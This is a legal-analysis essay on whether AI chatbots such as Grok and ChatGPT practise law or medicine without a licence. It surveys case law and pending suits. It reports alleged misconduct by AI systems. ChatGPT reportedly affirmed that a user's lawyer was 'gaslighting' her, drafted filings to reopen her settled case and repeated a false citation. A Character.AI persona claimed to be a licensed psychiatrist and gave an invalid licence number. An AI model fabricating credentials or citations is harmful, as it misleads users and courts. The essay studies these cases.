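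Parsons Technology sold Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that selected forms based on users' answers to its questions and produced finished documents. According to PastPaperHero's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Comm. v. Parsons Tech., Inc*, the program displayed a disclaimer when first opened, advising the user to consult an attorney. A Texas committee that enforces unauthorized-practice rules sued the company anyway. The state's statute covered any service that required legal skill, such as preparing a will. In January 1999, federal judge Barefoot Sanders ruled that the statute covered selling the program, and he banned the program throughout Texas.

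State legislators considered an exemption within months. Supporters argued that the program contained the same information as a book in a more convenient form, and that there were no documented consumer complaints about self-help materials. Opponents worried about "cyber lawyers," interactive videos that could question a user and give an opinion on her specific problem, and wanted them to meet the same licensing requirements as human lawyers. Legislators passed the exemption. The opponents' description fits a modern chatbot better than a 1999 program for filling in forms.

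The Texas legislature decided that selling software is not practicing law if the product clearly and conspicuously states that it is no substitute for an attorney's advice. The Fifth Circuit then vacated the injunction in *The Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc.* (1999) and sent the case back, without deciding whether Sanders had read the old statute correctly. His ruling is therefore weak support for New Mexico. But the Texas exemption does not help Musk's companies in Santa Fe, because New Mexico's section 36-2-27 has no similar exemption. In Texas, a chatbot with a prominent warning might be free to answer all five of the tenant's questions, if a court counted it as the kind of software the legislature meant.

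### Bankruptcy software in *Reynoso*

The federal courts in California reached a result much more useful to Torrez. Frankfort Digital Services charged people to use web-based software that prepared their bankruptcy papers. The software restated a debtor's answers and determined where they belonged in the official forms, rather than just copying them in, according to Blackman's *When does software engage in the unauthorized practice of law?* (2012). It also selected exemptions, the legal grounds on which a bankrupt person can keep certain property, and supplied citations to support them. Frankfort's website promoted the product as an expert system that "knows the law," according to Goldman's *Bankruptcy Expert System is Practice of Law*.

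In 2007 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the finding that Frankfort had engaged in unauthorized practice. Judge Fletcher (2007) wrote the opinion, *In Re Jayson Reynoso*, and her reasons included Frankfort's claims of expertise and the way its software made legal choices for each debtor. The court treated the software's guidance as personal even though it was automated. FindLaw's *Software Provider Liable for Unauthorized Practice of Law in Ninth Circuit* points out that the panel limited its holding to the facts of the case and gave no opinion on whether software alone would count as legal practice.

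If a New Mexico judge followed *Reynoso*, the state would win most easily on the request to write the tenant's answer. A chatbot that drafts an answer has to decide which facts matter and which defenses to raise, much as Frankfort's software chose the exemptions. The decision does not bind New Mexico's courts, though, and it is unclear how the panel would have ruled without Frankfort's advertising.

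### LegalZoom in Missouri and North Carolina

LegalZoom, founded in 1999, sells legal documents online. *Unauthorized Practice of Law Claims Against LegalZoom* (2019) compares suits the company has faced in North Carolina, Missouri and California. In the Missouri case, *Janson v. LegalZoom*, customers sued to get their money back. They had answered an online questionnaire whose later questions depended on their earlier answers. LegalZoom's software then assembled a document, and an employee checked it for completeness, spelling and consistency before the company sent it out.

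Fortune's *Can software practice law* (2011) reported in June that federal judge Nanette Laughrey could either rule on LegalZoom's legality herself or leave the question to a jury. In August she refused to dismiss the main claim. Missouri law allowed a company to sell blank forms with general instructions, but in her view LegalZoom had gone further by preparing the document for the customer. She based this on what LegalZoom's people did, including those who designed the questionnaire, and not on the service being online. The parties settled before trial, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. LegalZoom compensated customers and continued to do business in Missouri.

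North Carolina ended up with a detailed statute. Its State Bar, the agency that regulates lawyers there, told LegalZoom in 2008 to stop offering its document service to residents. LegalZoom sued in 2011, and the two sides settled in 2015 and agreed to support legislation, which lawmakers passed in 2016. Under the statute, running a website with interactive software that generates a legal document from a customer's answers is not practicing law, provided that the company meets several conditions:

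- A lawyer licensed in North Carolina has reviewed every blank template, including every clause that could appear in the finished document.
- Customers can see the template or the finished document before they pay.
- The company tells them that its forms are no substitute for a lawyer's advice or services.
- It does not disclaim liability or limit the damages that customers can recover.
- It registers with the State Bar.

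Texas only requires a publisher to print a warning, whereas North Carolina requires a provider to have a lawyer check its work and to accept liability if a document is defective.

### How the tests apply to the tenant

No New Mexico court has applied any of these approaches to a chatbot. The table gives the likely result if a judge applied each one to the tenant's questions.

| Question | New Mexico courts' definition of advice | *Guardian Abstract* | Stevens's dissent in *Dacey* | *Reynoso* |
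|---|---|---|---|---|
| What notice does the law require? | Information | Not practice | Not practice | Not practice |
| When is the last day I can pay? | Advice, if read strictly | Probably not practice | Depends on relationship | Probably not practice |
| Do I owe the late fee? | Advice | Probably practice | Depends on relationship | Possibly practice |
| Should I pay, leave or fight? | Advice | Practice | Depends on relationship | Probably practice |
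| Write my answer | More than information | Practice | Depends on relationship | Probably practice |

The tests give different results for the deadline. The courts' definition depends only on whether the answer applies the law to the tenant's facts, and counting from her Wednesday does. Under *Guardian Abstract*, the 1978 decision about title companies, it also matters whether the work takes more legal skill than an average citizen has, and an average citizen who knows the weekend rule can count three days. The late fee also needs only simple arithmetic, but the answer tells the tenant what her rights are against her landlord, and *Guardian Abstract* treats that kind of personal advice as a lawyer's work.

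Stevens's test is the most favorable to the companies. Four of the tenant's questions concern a particular person in a particular situation, but Stevens also required a relationship of confidence and trust. xAI could argue that the tenant has no such relationship with a program. New Mexico could reply that she is relying on Grok's judgment about her own case, which is what Stevens found missing between Dacey and his readers.

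### Why a chatbot fits none of the categories

A chatbot resembles Dacey's book in that one company offers the same product to everyone, and nobody at the company knows that this tenant exists. But it also resembles an adviser, because the tenant can describe her notice, get an answer about it and then ask what happens if she pays only part of the money. Eager's complaint about wholesale, particularized advice fits Grok well, though it fit Dacey's book poorly because every reader got identical pages. The New York courts rejected his view in a case where the advice was not really particularized, so *Dacey* doesn't settle how they would have ruled if it had been.

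Document software is closer to a chatbot, but the developers of a program like Quicken Family Lawyer decide in advance which answers lead to which clauses. A lawyer can therefore check every path through the questionnaire, which makes North Carolina's template rule workable. A chatbot composes new text for each user, so the lawyer has no blank template to review. North Carolina's exemption also covers only generating documents, so it would not protect a company whose chatbot told the tenant to fight, even if a lawyer had carefully checked the forms.

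A chatbot also has no employees who review each answer, as LegalZoom did in Missouri. That weakens the comparison with *Janson*, where Laughrey put much weight on the human role. But it would be odd if LegalZoom could have avoided the claim just by no longer having employees check for spelling mistakes. The companies' better argument is that no person at xAI made the legal choices in the tenant's answer. Whether that helps them depends on who practices law when a program does the work.

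Instead of asking whether she owes the late fee, the tenant can also ask how much a New Mexico landlord may charge in late fees on rent of $1,000. The answer is still $50, but it now looks like general information. If she mentioned her notice earlier in the conversation, it is hard to say whether she is asking for information or advice. Publishers don't have this problem because a book's text stays the same whatever the reader has in mind.

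### Whether the state's theory covers any answer

Frieth reads the state's theory broadly, so that any answer about a person's own rights counts as practicing law, even one that only states the three-day rule. The narrow reading covers only documents drafted for a user's case and answers that apply the law to the user's facts.

The complaint's reported wording favors the broad reading, because the state's allegation about Grok's legal statements does not distinguish general statements from personal ones. The allegation about the missing warnings fits the narrow reading somewhat better, since people mostly need a professional for their own circumstances.

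However, the broad reading would be hard to defend in court because New Mexico's own judiciary does not follow it. The HelpLine's staff, who are not lawyers, explain court procedures to callers with real cases. The courts describe this work as information rather than advice, not as an exception for staff. That would weaken any argument by Torrez that the supreme court may permit its own staff to do what others may not. Landlords are an even more awkward example for the broad reading. The official three-day notice states the tenant's right to a hearing, so a landlord who is not a lawyer and hands it over is informing the tenant of her rights in her own dispute.

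*Guardian Abstract* also supports the narrow reading, and *Norvell*'s list includes legal advice but not legal information. A judge in Santa Fe who wanted to rule for the state would therefore have good grounds for the narrow reading and very little support for the broad one, and could adopt the narrow reading even if the state asks for a broader one in its complaint.

The narrow reading still does not resolve Frieth's worry. It would let Grok tell the tenant about the three-day rule, but under the courts' own definition it could cover Grok's answers to everything else she asked, including her deadline to pay. Most people who consult a chatbot about eviction already have a notice and want to know what it means for them.

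## Who practices when a chatbot answers

Suppose the court in Santa Fe agrees that telling the tenant to fight her eviction is practicing law. New Mexico still has to show that one of the defendants did the practicing. Its argument has to run like this:

1. Grok's answer is the practice of law.
2. A program cannot be held to account, so some person or company must be responsible for the practice.
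3. That is one of Musk's companies, or Musk himself.

The companies could concede that the answer is legal advice but argue that a program is not a person and cannot hold a license, that its maker knows neither the tenant nor her case, and that she is representing herself, which she may do with any tool she likes. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is making versions of these arguments in a federal court in Chicago, where an insurance company sued it about nine months before New Mexico sued over Grok.

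### The settlement that ChatGPT allegedly helped reopen

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance through her employer. The insurer, Nippon Life (2026), says in a complaint filed on March 4, 2026, that it approved her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in 2019 and stopped paying in 2021. She sued, and they settled in January 2024. Dela Torre took a payment and gave up all claims connected with the policy, and the court dismissed her case with prejudice, so she could not bring it again.

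A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her it was impossible. Nippon alleges that she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted," and that ChatGPT answered that she was. She fired her lawyers and tried to reopen the case with a motion that Nippon says ChatGPT drafted. The judge denied it in February 2025, writing that her second thoughts "are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit."

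By then Dela Torre had started a second lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it. Nippon alleges that she used ChatGPT to prepare 30 more papers in the old case and 44 motions and similar papers in the new one. It alleges the same of 14 requests for judicial notice, which ask a court to accept a fact as beyond dispute.

One request cited *Carr v. Gateway* as a 2013 federal decision. Nippon's lawyers looked up the citation and found unrelated cases about overtime pay and job discrimination. When they asked ChatGPT about *Carr*, it described the case and repeated the false citation. AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life Insurance Sues OpenAI for Practicing Law Without a License* refers to several filings with nonexistent cases, but the complaint identifies only this one. Bayles (2026), in *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use*, found that the Illinois Supreme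 Court decided a case of the same name, about arbitration in a consumer dispute, in 2011. ChatGPT seems to have given a real case the wrong court, year and subject.

Nippon says this cost it about $300,000. It wants that money back, $10 million in punitive damages, and orders forbidding OpenAI to help Dela Torre or to practice law in Illinois. Besides unlicensed practice, it accuses OpenAI of inducing her to break the settlement and of aiding her abuse of the court process.

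Nippon alleges that ChatGPT practiced law in Illinois without a license by helping Dela Torre with her papers, and concludes from this that OpenAI is guilty. New Mexico's claim also depends on holding a company responsible for what its program did, and Nippon's complaint does little to justify that step.

### Whether software has to be a "person"

On May 15, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss Nippon's lawsuit. It argued that a program like ChatGPT is not a person and has no legal knowledge or skill to apply, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. The Illinois statute that Nippon relies on says "no person" may practice law without a license. According to Curtis-Ives (2026) in *ChatGPT on trial*, the core legal question is whether suing the developer brings the case within that statute.

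The word "person" is probably a smaller obstacle in New Mexico. The state has sued companies, and its courts have long applied the rules on legal practice to them. The defendants in *Norvell*, *Guardian Abstract* and *Salas* were a credit bureau, title companies and a credit union, all of which had acted through employees without law licenses. Being unable to take the bar exam was no defense. If a company may not give legal advice through an unlicensed clerk, it is hard to see why it could do so through a program.

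However, a clerk is a person who can practice law, and the employer is responsible for what the clerk does. If Grok cannot practice law because it is not a person, xAI cannot be responsible for Grok's practice of law. The state would do better to argue that xAI itself practices law through Grok. *Reynoso* supports this approach, because the Ninth Circuit held that Frankfort had practiced law even though its software worked out which exemptions a bankrupt customer could claim. So does the Missouri case against LegalZoom. Bayles recalls that the judge in that case wrote that using a computer program instead of pen and paper "does not change the essence of the transaction." But LegalZoom's employees checked the documents, while nobody checks Grok's answers before users see them.

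Nippon could have made this step easier. Kalish (2026) points out in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that Nippon did not use a separate Illinois statute, dating from 1917, that forbids corporations to provide legal services. It relied instead on a law from the mid-1800s written for unlicensed individuals. According to Internet and Technology Law's *Law firm suit against AI legal subscription service dismissed*, an Illinois law firm had invoked both statutes in an earlier suit against DoNotPay, a subscription service that called itself a robot lawyer.

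In New Mexico, Musk's companies could use a different argument, OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT has no legal knowledge, to dispute the fifth sign of legal practice in *Norvell*, a service that requires legal knowledge or skill. But a service can require knowledge that its provider lacks. A swindler who drafts wills by guesswork has no legal knowledge, and licensing rules exist partly to stop him.

Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency because its motion denies that ChatGPT uses legal knowledge but also praises it as a helpful tool that advances access to justice. Those positions are compatible up to a point, since a law book is also helpful without using legal knowledge. But the denial is harder to defend if, as Nippon alleges, ChatGPT has passed the bar exam used in many states.

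### Whether the company has to know about the case

A lawyer normally knows who the client is and what the case is about. OpenAI says ChatGPT only predicts likely words and cannot have the knowledge or intent needed to induce a breach of contract or aid an abuse of process. Nippon replied in July that OpenAI is responsible for its tool, as other manufacturers are for theirs. It also argued that how OpenAI trained the model showed its intent, and that the company knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats.

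Nippon later asked to file another brief, according to *Insurer Wants More Briefing After It Says Posthack Comments Show ChatGPT Intent* (Mealey's, 2026). After its AI agents hacked another company, OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on their goal. Nippon says this contradicts the view that ChatGPT merely predicts words.

Most of this dispute concerns Nippon's other two claims. The penalties in New Mexico's 2011 act apply regardless of intent, so OpenAI could win in Chicago on knowledge and intent without helping Musk's companies much. Not knowing about the user's case would help them mainly if the court followed Stevens's dissent in *Dacey* and required a relationship of confidence between adviser and client.

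Even then, they could not claim ignorance of what people do with Grok. Rankin reported that SpaceX's AI subsidiary said in November that when users try to get around its safeguards to make nonconsensual sexual images, it acts against their accounts and notifies the police. A company that can detect those requests could presumably detect questions about eviction notices too, though that would still be far from knowing the tenant's case.

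Nippon's comparison with manufacturers also has a weakness. A carmaker may be liable for an accident caused by bad brakes without being the driver, and OpenAI could likewise be liable for a badly designed chatbot without having practiced law. In Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, Eran Kahana, a lawyer who specializes in AI, prefers to treat the case as one of defective design. In a later Stanford post, *Architectural Negligence*, he says the defect is that nothing in ChatGPT's design makes it refuse to give legal advice.

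Kahana thinks that ChatGPT engaged in unauthorized practice when it told Dela Torre that her lawyer's advice was wrong. But according to Nippon, ChatGPT's first answer described the tone of the lawyer's letter as dismissive and manipulative, which a friend with no legal training might also have said. The motion to reopen the case is a much clearer example of unauthorized practice, because drafting it meant choosing legal grounds for her.

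### Whether the user is just using a tool

OpenAI says Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT to do it, and that the judge in her own cases was responsible for dealing with bad arguments. In July it repeated that Nippon should bring its complaints against her, not the tool she used, according to *OpenAI Says Law, Privilege Bar Insurer's Pro Se Legal Advice Suit* (Mealey's, 2026).

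New Mexico also lets people represent themselves, but a tenant's right to do so does not automatically cover whoever helps her. An unlicensed friend who had done what ChatGPT allegedly did would not be exempt under it, as Kalish notes. Frankfort lost even though its customers were preparing their own bankruptcy papers.

In *GPT, Esquire*, Pierga (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from *Togstad*, a Minnesota case. Under *Togstad*, a person becomes a lawyer's client by seeking and receiving legal advice in circumstances where a reasonable person would rely on it. Pierga argues that a human who did for Dela Torre what ChatGPT did would probably have been practicing law. That seems right, but *Togstad* involved an actual lawyer, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a human adviser of any kind.

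Courts have started calling chatbots tools when deciding whether a user's opponents may see the chats, and Bayles describes three such rulings. In New York, Judge Jed Rakoff decided that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, were not privileged, partly because Claude was not his attorney. Magistrate judges in Michigan and Colorado protected material that people without lawyers had prepared with chatbots for their cases, and the Michigan judge described chatbots as "tools, not persons." Musk's companies can quote that phrase, but it does not establish whether a chatbot is the user's tool or the company's.

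In 2006, the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, described computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Under that description, Grok could be the instrument of either the tenant or xAI. The tenant uses Grok when she types a question and decides what to do with the answer, and xAI uses it to provide her with a service.

The second description fits how chatbots work. Nippon says in its complaint that a user's question goes to OpenAI's servers, where the model produces a response and sends it back. Dacey's publisher had finished its work before a reader opened the book, whereas a chatbot company's computers produce the answer after the user describes the problem. This is probably New Mexico's best reply to the argument that Grok is just a tool. The reply would be much weaker if the tenant had downloaded a model and run it on her own laptop,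 because its maker would then have no part in producing the answer.

### OpenAI's change of terms

On October 29, 2025, OpenAI changed its usage policies. They now forbid people to use ChatGPT for legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. Nippon alleges that OpenAI had no such rule before and waited to add one although it knew people were using ChatGPT for legal help. OpenAI said at the time of the change that the restriction was not new and that ChatGPT's behavior had not changed.

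Nippon may have trouble using the change as an admission. Federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs prove fault by showing that a defendant took precautions after the harm, because that would discourage companies from taking them. Nippon could still use the change for other purposes, such as showing that OpenAI could have set such a rule earlier.

Mark McCreary, a lawyer quoted by Bayles, expects OpenAI's new terms to protect the company against claims involving future litigants. That is plausible when a user agrees to the terms and then sues over bad advice. But Nippon, Dela Torre's opponent, never agreed to them, and neither has any state. If producing legal advice for the public without a license is unlawful, a company can't make it lawful by forbidding customers to ask for advice that its product still gives. If OpenAI enforced the rule by having ChatGPT refuse, there would be no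 advice to complain of.

### Suing as an opponent and suing as a state

The Chicago court has not decided any of this. According to Houston Harbaugh's *When the Chatbot Reopens a Closed File*, both sides had filed their main arguments on OpenAI's motion by July, and Judge Kness had put the motion on hold while the court considered whether to reassign the case because of its connection with Dela Torre's lawsuits. The case was still pending on October 9, so New Mexico has no ruling from it to cite.

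The judge may never decide who practices law when ChatGPT answers. OpenAI also argues that only licensed attorneys can sue over unauthorized practice in Illinois, which would exclude an insurance company. It says the litigation privilege, which protects people from being sued over what they file in court, also bars the claims.

Even lawyers have had trouble bringing such a case. In 2023, a judge dismissed the law firm MillerKing's suit against DoNotPay because the firm had not adequately alleged that it lost clients or suffered damage to its reputation because of the service, as ABA Journal's *Judge tosses UPL suit against 'robot lawyer' DoNotPay* reports. Nippon can cite its legal bills as harm, but if OpenAI is right about Illinois law, a private plaintiff in federal court there must also be a licensed attorney.

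Torrez has neither problem, because the 2011 act lets him sue without showing that anyone lost money. After *Salas*, a company in Nippon's position would also have a better chance in New Mexico than in Illinois.

Nippon's position is also awkward because licensing rules are mainly meant to protect the person who gets the advice, and Dela Torre is not complaining about ChatGPT. She has described it in a court filing as designed to help people like her who have no lawyer. In July she filed a notice in the OpenAI case accusing Nippon of portraying her as a vengeful, calculating litigant in one court and as a helpless victim in another.

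She has a point. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT induced her to break the settlement, but also that anger at the insurer drove her to keep filing. If she would have gone back to court anyway, ChatGPT may only have let her file more papers, faster. Nippon also alleges that she could not have kept up the volume without it, which might be enough to recover some of the $300,000. New Mexico can avoid this problem as long as it seeks penalties and an injunction rather than compensation for particular losses.

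Nippon's advantage is that it can show a court one user, the papers she filed and a false citation that ChatGPT repeated when asked. New Mexico's claim concerns Grok's answers to the public in general, and the state will need its own examples. It also has to persuade the court that an order would protect Grok's users, some of whom may think, like Dela Torre, that they are better off with the chatbot.

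### Work that a machine can do

Musk's companies could also use a case about overtime pay to argue that Grok's output is not legal practice. David Lola, a lawyer licensed in California, reviewed documents in North Carolina for the law firm Skadden, Arps, at $25 an hour. Federal law denies overtime to lawyers who are practicing law, so Lola argued that he had not been practicing it. He said he only looked for set search terms, sorted documents into fixed categories and sometimes blacked out passages according to instructions.

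In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York revived the lawsuit *Lola v. Skadden*. The judges noted that both sides had agreed at the hearing that a person reviewing documents is not practicing law when doing tasks that a machine could do entirely. xAI could argue that a machine can, by definition, do everything Grok does, so none of it can be legal practice.

Taken literally, the argument that work a machine could do is not law practice would exempt far too much. Chatbots now write whole motions, so a disbarred lawyer could sell motions too. As software improved, licensing would cover less work, whether a person or a program did it.

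The court didn't need such a broad rule. It read North Carolina law as requiring at least some independent legal judgment, and in 2015 it was reasonable to assume that a task a machine could do entirely needed none. The decision was also an unpublished order that does not bind later courts. The useful question for New Mexico is whether the task would take legal judgment if a person did it. Choosing the tenant's defenses would, but counting the days on her notice would not, as *Guardian Abstract* already suggests.

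### Air Canada's chatbot

A small Canadian case is more helpful to the state. In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him he could book at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. This was wrong, as another page on the same website made clear, and the airline refused to pay.

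In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before a British Columbia tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information given by its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission." It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

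*Moffatt* supports treating Grok's answers as statements by xAI, but it doesn't show that such statements are the practice of law. Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own fares, which a customer would expect the airline to know, and the claim was for careless misstatement. Nobody suggested that Air Canada needed a license to answer. The decision does not bind other Canadian tribunals or American courts.

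In an American case that went the other way, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation because ChatGPT had falsely described him as a party to a federal lawsuit. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. She did so because the journalist who received the false answer had not believed it, and because Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss. She did not rule that ChatGPT's words were attributable to no one. New Mexico does not have to meet these requirements of defamation law to show unlicensed practice.

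### Which company, and whether Musk

If Grok's answers count as a company's legal practice, xAI is the obvious candidate because it develops the chatbot. X Corp. could be another if it offers Grok to users of its social network. The claim against SpaceX is less direct because owning a subsidiary does not normally make a parent company liable for what the subsidiary does. X Payments LLC is the strangest defendant on this claim because nothing in the early accounts of the suit connects it with legal answers. The state will probably need its allegation that all the companies operated as a single business to keep X Payments in the claim.

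The state would have to prove Musk's own liability separately. The head of a company can be personally liable for wrongdoing that he directs or takes part in, but not merely because he is in charge. Faisal reports that the state alleges the warnings about Grok's images went to Musk as well as xAI. Those warnings would not show that he was involved in Grok's advice to tenants. The state would need evidence that he made a decision about the legal answers, such as an order to let Grok give personal advice or to remove the disclaimer that it is no substitute for a lawyer.

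## Claims to be licensed, disclaimers and deception

If someone at xAI did decide to drop the disclaimer, it would matter a great deal for some legal claims and perhaps not at all for others. Giving legal advice without a license, pretending to have one and exaggerating the quality of a legal service are separate wrongs, and each requires different evidence.

A disbarred lawyer who drafts contracts for clients is practicing without a license, even if he is honest about having lost it. A man who puts "attorney" on his office door has held himself out as licensed, even if he never gets a client. A company that tells customers its product is software, but falsely claims that it works as well as a lawyer, has deceived them about its quality.

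| Wrong | Main New Mexico law | What the state has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Practicing without a license | Section 36-2-27 and the supreme court's Rule 24-101 | The defendant did work reserved for lawyers |
| Holding out | Section 36-2-27 | The defendant presented itself as a lawyer, whether or not it advised anyone |
| Deceiving customers | Unfair Practices Act | The defendant knowingly misled people in connection with a sale or similar transaction |

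A New York bill on chatbots shows how easily unlicensed practice is confused with false claims to be licensed. Its sponsor, state senator Kristen Gonzalez (2026), distinguished the two in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, explaining that New York forbids people to practice certain professions without a license and also makes it a crime to pretend to have one. The official summary from the New York State Senate (2025) describes liability for a chatbot "impersonating" licensed professionals. But according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, the first draft also restricted substantive answers that would be unauthorized practice if a human gave them. A chatbot could break that rule while telling every user that it was not a lawyer.

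New Mexico's fourth claim is that Grok practiced without a license. Early accounts of the complaint do not mention Grok calling itself a lawyer or giving anyone a bar number, so the state does not seem to be arguing that Grok held itself out as a lawyer when it gave legal answers.

The missing disclaimers fit a deception claim better. Under the Unfair Practices Act, a business can deceive people by failing to state a material fact if the omission tends to mislead them. The state would have to identify that fact. Most people who use Grok know that it is a program, not an attorney. They are less likely to know how often it gets the law wrong, so a warning about errors would probably matter more to them than a reminder that it has no license.

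### Pennsylvania's case over a chatbot psychiatrist

Pennsylvania has brought the clearest case about a chatbot that claimed to be licensed. The case is against Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, a website and app where people chat with user-created characters. The service has more than 20 million monthly users and over 18 million characters. A basic account is free, and a subscription costs $9.99 a month.

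Pennsylvania filed suit on May 1, 2026. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account and searched for "psychiatry." He found many characters and chose Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April.

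The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. He asked whether it could do the assessment itself, to see if medication might help, and it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed to have studied at Imperial College London, to have practiced for seven years and to be registered in Britain. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there too and gave PS306189, which is not a valid medical license number in the state.

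Some summaries make the exchange sound worse than the complaint does. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026), the chatbot, Emilie, said it was authorized to prescribe medication. In the complaint, Emilie claims only that it could carry out the assessment.

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practice medicine, purport to practice it, or "hold forth as authorized" to practice it. The state does not have to show that anyone was harmed. If it proves a violation, the court must order the defendant to stop.

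Pennsylvania's complaint accuses the company of unlawful practice, but its detailed allegations are about the title of psychiatrist and the false license number. The state does not argue that a chatbot would be practicing medicine if it mentioned depression to a sad user without claiming to be a doctor. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration described the suit mainly in the same terms, although it also said it wanted to stop companion bots from providing medical advice. Pennsylvania could therefore win completely without establishing the point New Mexico needs, that the content of an answer can be unlicensed practice even when the chatbot claims no credentials.

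Pennsylvania has asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. It has not asked for damages. Law firms that wrote about the case in May and June reported no ruling on the injunction request.

### Whether the label of fiction is a defense

Character Technologies declined to comment on Pennsylvania's suit but defended its service. In a statement in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*, the company said that its characters are user-created fiction for entertainment and that every chat has a prominent disclaimer that the character is not a real person. *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI after its chatbot allegedly told a state investigator* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company also tells users to treat everything the characters write as fiction and not to rely on them for professional advice.

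The company also argues that people who know a conversation is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it, according to the law firm Dechert. That would be a good defense against a user who sued for fraud, but it is weaker against Pennsylvania, which does not have to prove that any user relied on the conversation.

The company could argue more strongly that playing a licensed professional is not holding oneself out as one. Even a convincing actor who plays a psychiatrist is not claiming a license, because the audience understands that he is acting. The investigator also created his own character before he talked to Emilie, so the company could say that both sides were role-playing.

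Unlike someone watching a play, the investigator described symptoms as his own and asked the character whether medication would help. He also asked a factual question about a license in his home state and got a specific, false answer. A general notice that everything is fiction doesn't help much when the character insists that its license is real. The state seems to have the stronger argument about that exchange. Its argument about Emilie's description seems weaker, because a user could have written the description purely as the setting for a story.

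Other companies' chatbots have made similar claims. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose* (White, 2026) reported that characters on five other websites, including Replika and Talkie, gave a false Pennsylvania medical license number when a reporter asked for one. The reporter used existing characters where possible and otherwise created a doctor by typing a description. A user who has just invented a doctor is unlikely to think it is licensed. Still, the tests show that these systems will make up a license number on request, and a company could discover this by testing its own product.

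Jordan Cohen, a health care lawyer quoted in TechTarget's *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI*, expects Character.AI to invoke Section 230, which gives federal protection to online services that host other people's content. A user may have written Emilie's description, but Character.AI's model produced the license number during the chat. Cohen thinks courts may hesitate to protect a company that tunes its model and limits what the model can produce.

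### An assistant that claims no credentials

The tenant who shows Grok her eviction notice is in a different position from Emilie's visitors. If Grok tells her that she owes $1,050 and should fight the eviction, it has made no claim about its own qualifications, even if it sounds confident.

Grok could still hold itself out as a lawyer in a particular conversation. If the tenant asked it to play her attorney, she would know it was pretending. But if she then asked whether it was really licensed in New Mexico and it gave her a bar number, the state would have a case much like Pennsylvania's. Investigators could check this in an afternoon, and the state would probably have emphasized any false bar numbers Grok gave them.

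Florida used consumer-protection law against the maker of a general-purpose assistant. According to McDermott's *Character flaw*, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, alleging that their promotion of ChatGPT led people to think it could diagnose medical conditions. On that theory, the state must show that the promotion misled people, but it doesn't have to define the practice of medicine. Texas has been investigating Character.AI and Meta on similar grounds since August 2025.

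New Mexico's licensing claim is more ambitious than Pennsylvania's or Florida's case. Pennsylvania can point to a false license number, and Florida can point to marketing. If New Mexico wins on the theory that Grok's answers are themselves the practice of law, a company could be liable even if its chatbot never claimed a license and its advertising was accurate.

### DoNotPay, the "robot lawyer"

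The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, brought a case against DoNotPay over the quality of its service. The subscription company, which survived a law firm's suit in 2023, had advertised itself as the world's first robot lawyer and told customers that they could sue for assault without a lawyer and produce valid legal documents in no time.

In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired any attorneys. The company had also offered to check small businesses' websites for hundreds of legal violations, using only an email address. The FTC alleged that this did not work as promised.

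DoNotPay settled without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $193,000 and to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. The final order, which the FTC approved in early 2025, bars the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence for the claim.

The FTC did not accuse DoNotPay of practicing law without a license, and the order does not stop the company from helping people with legal problems. DoNotPay may compare itself with a lawyer if it can prove that the comparison is accurate. Such evidence would not help Character Technologies, because Emilie's license number would be false even if Emilie had assessed the investigator perfectly.

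New Mexico could bring a similar case over Grok if the companies had oversold its legal ability. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk said that on academic questions it was better than PhD level in every subject. But that is not a promise that Grok can handle an eviction, and a court might dismiss it as boasting that customers don't take literally. DoNotPay, by contrast, made claims specifically about legal work and used them to sell subscriptions to people with legal problems.

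### How often chatbots give a disclaimer

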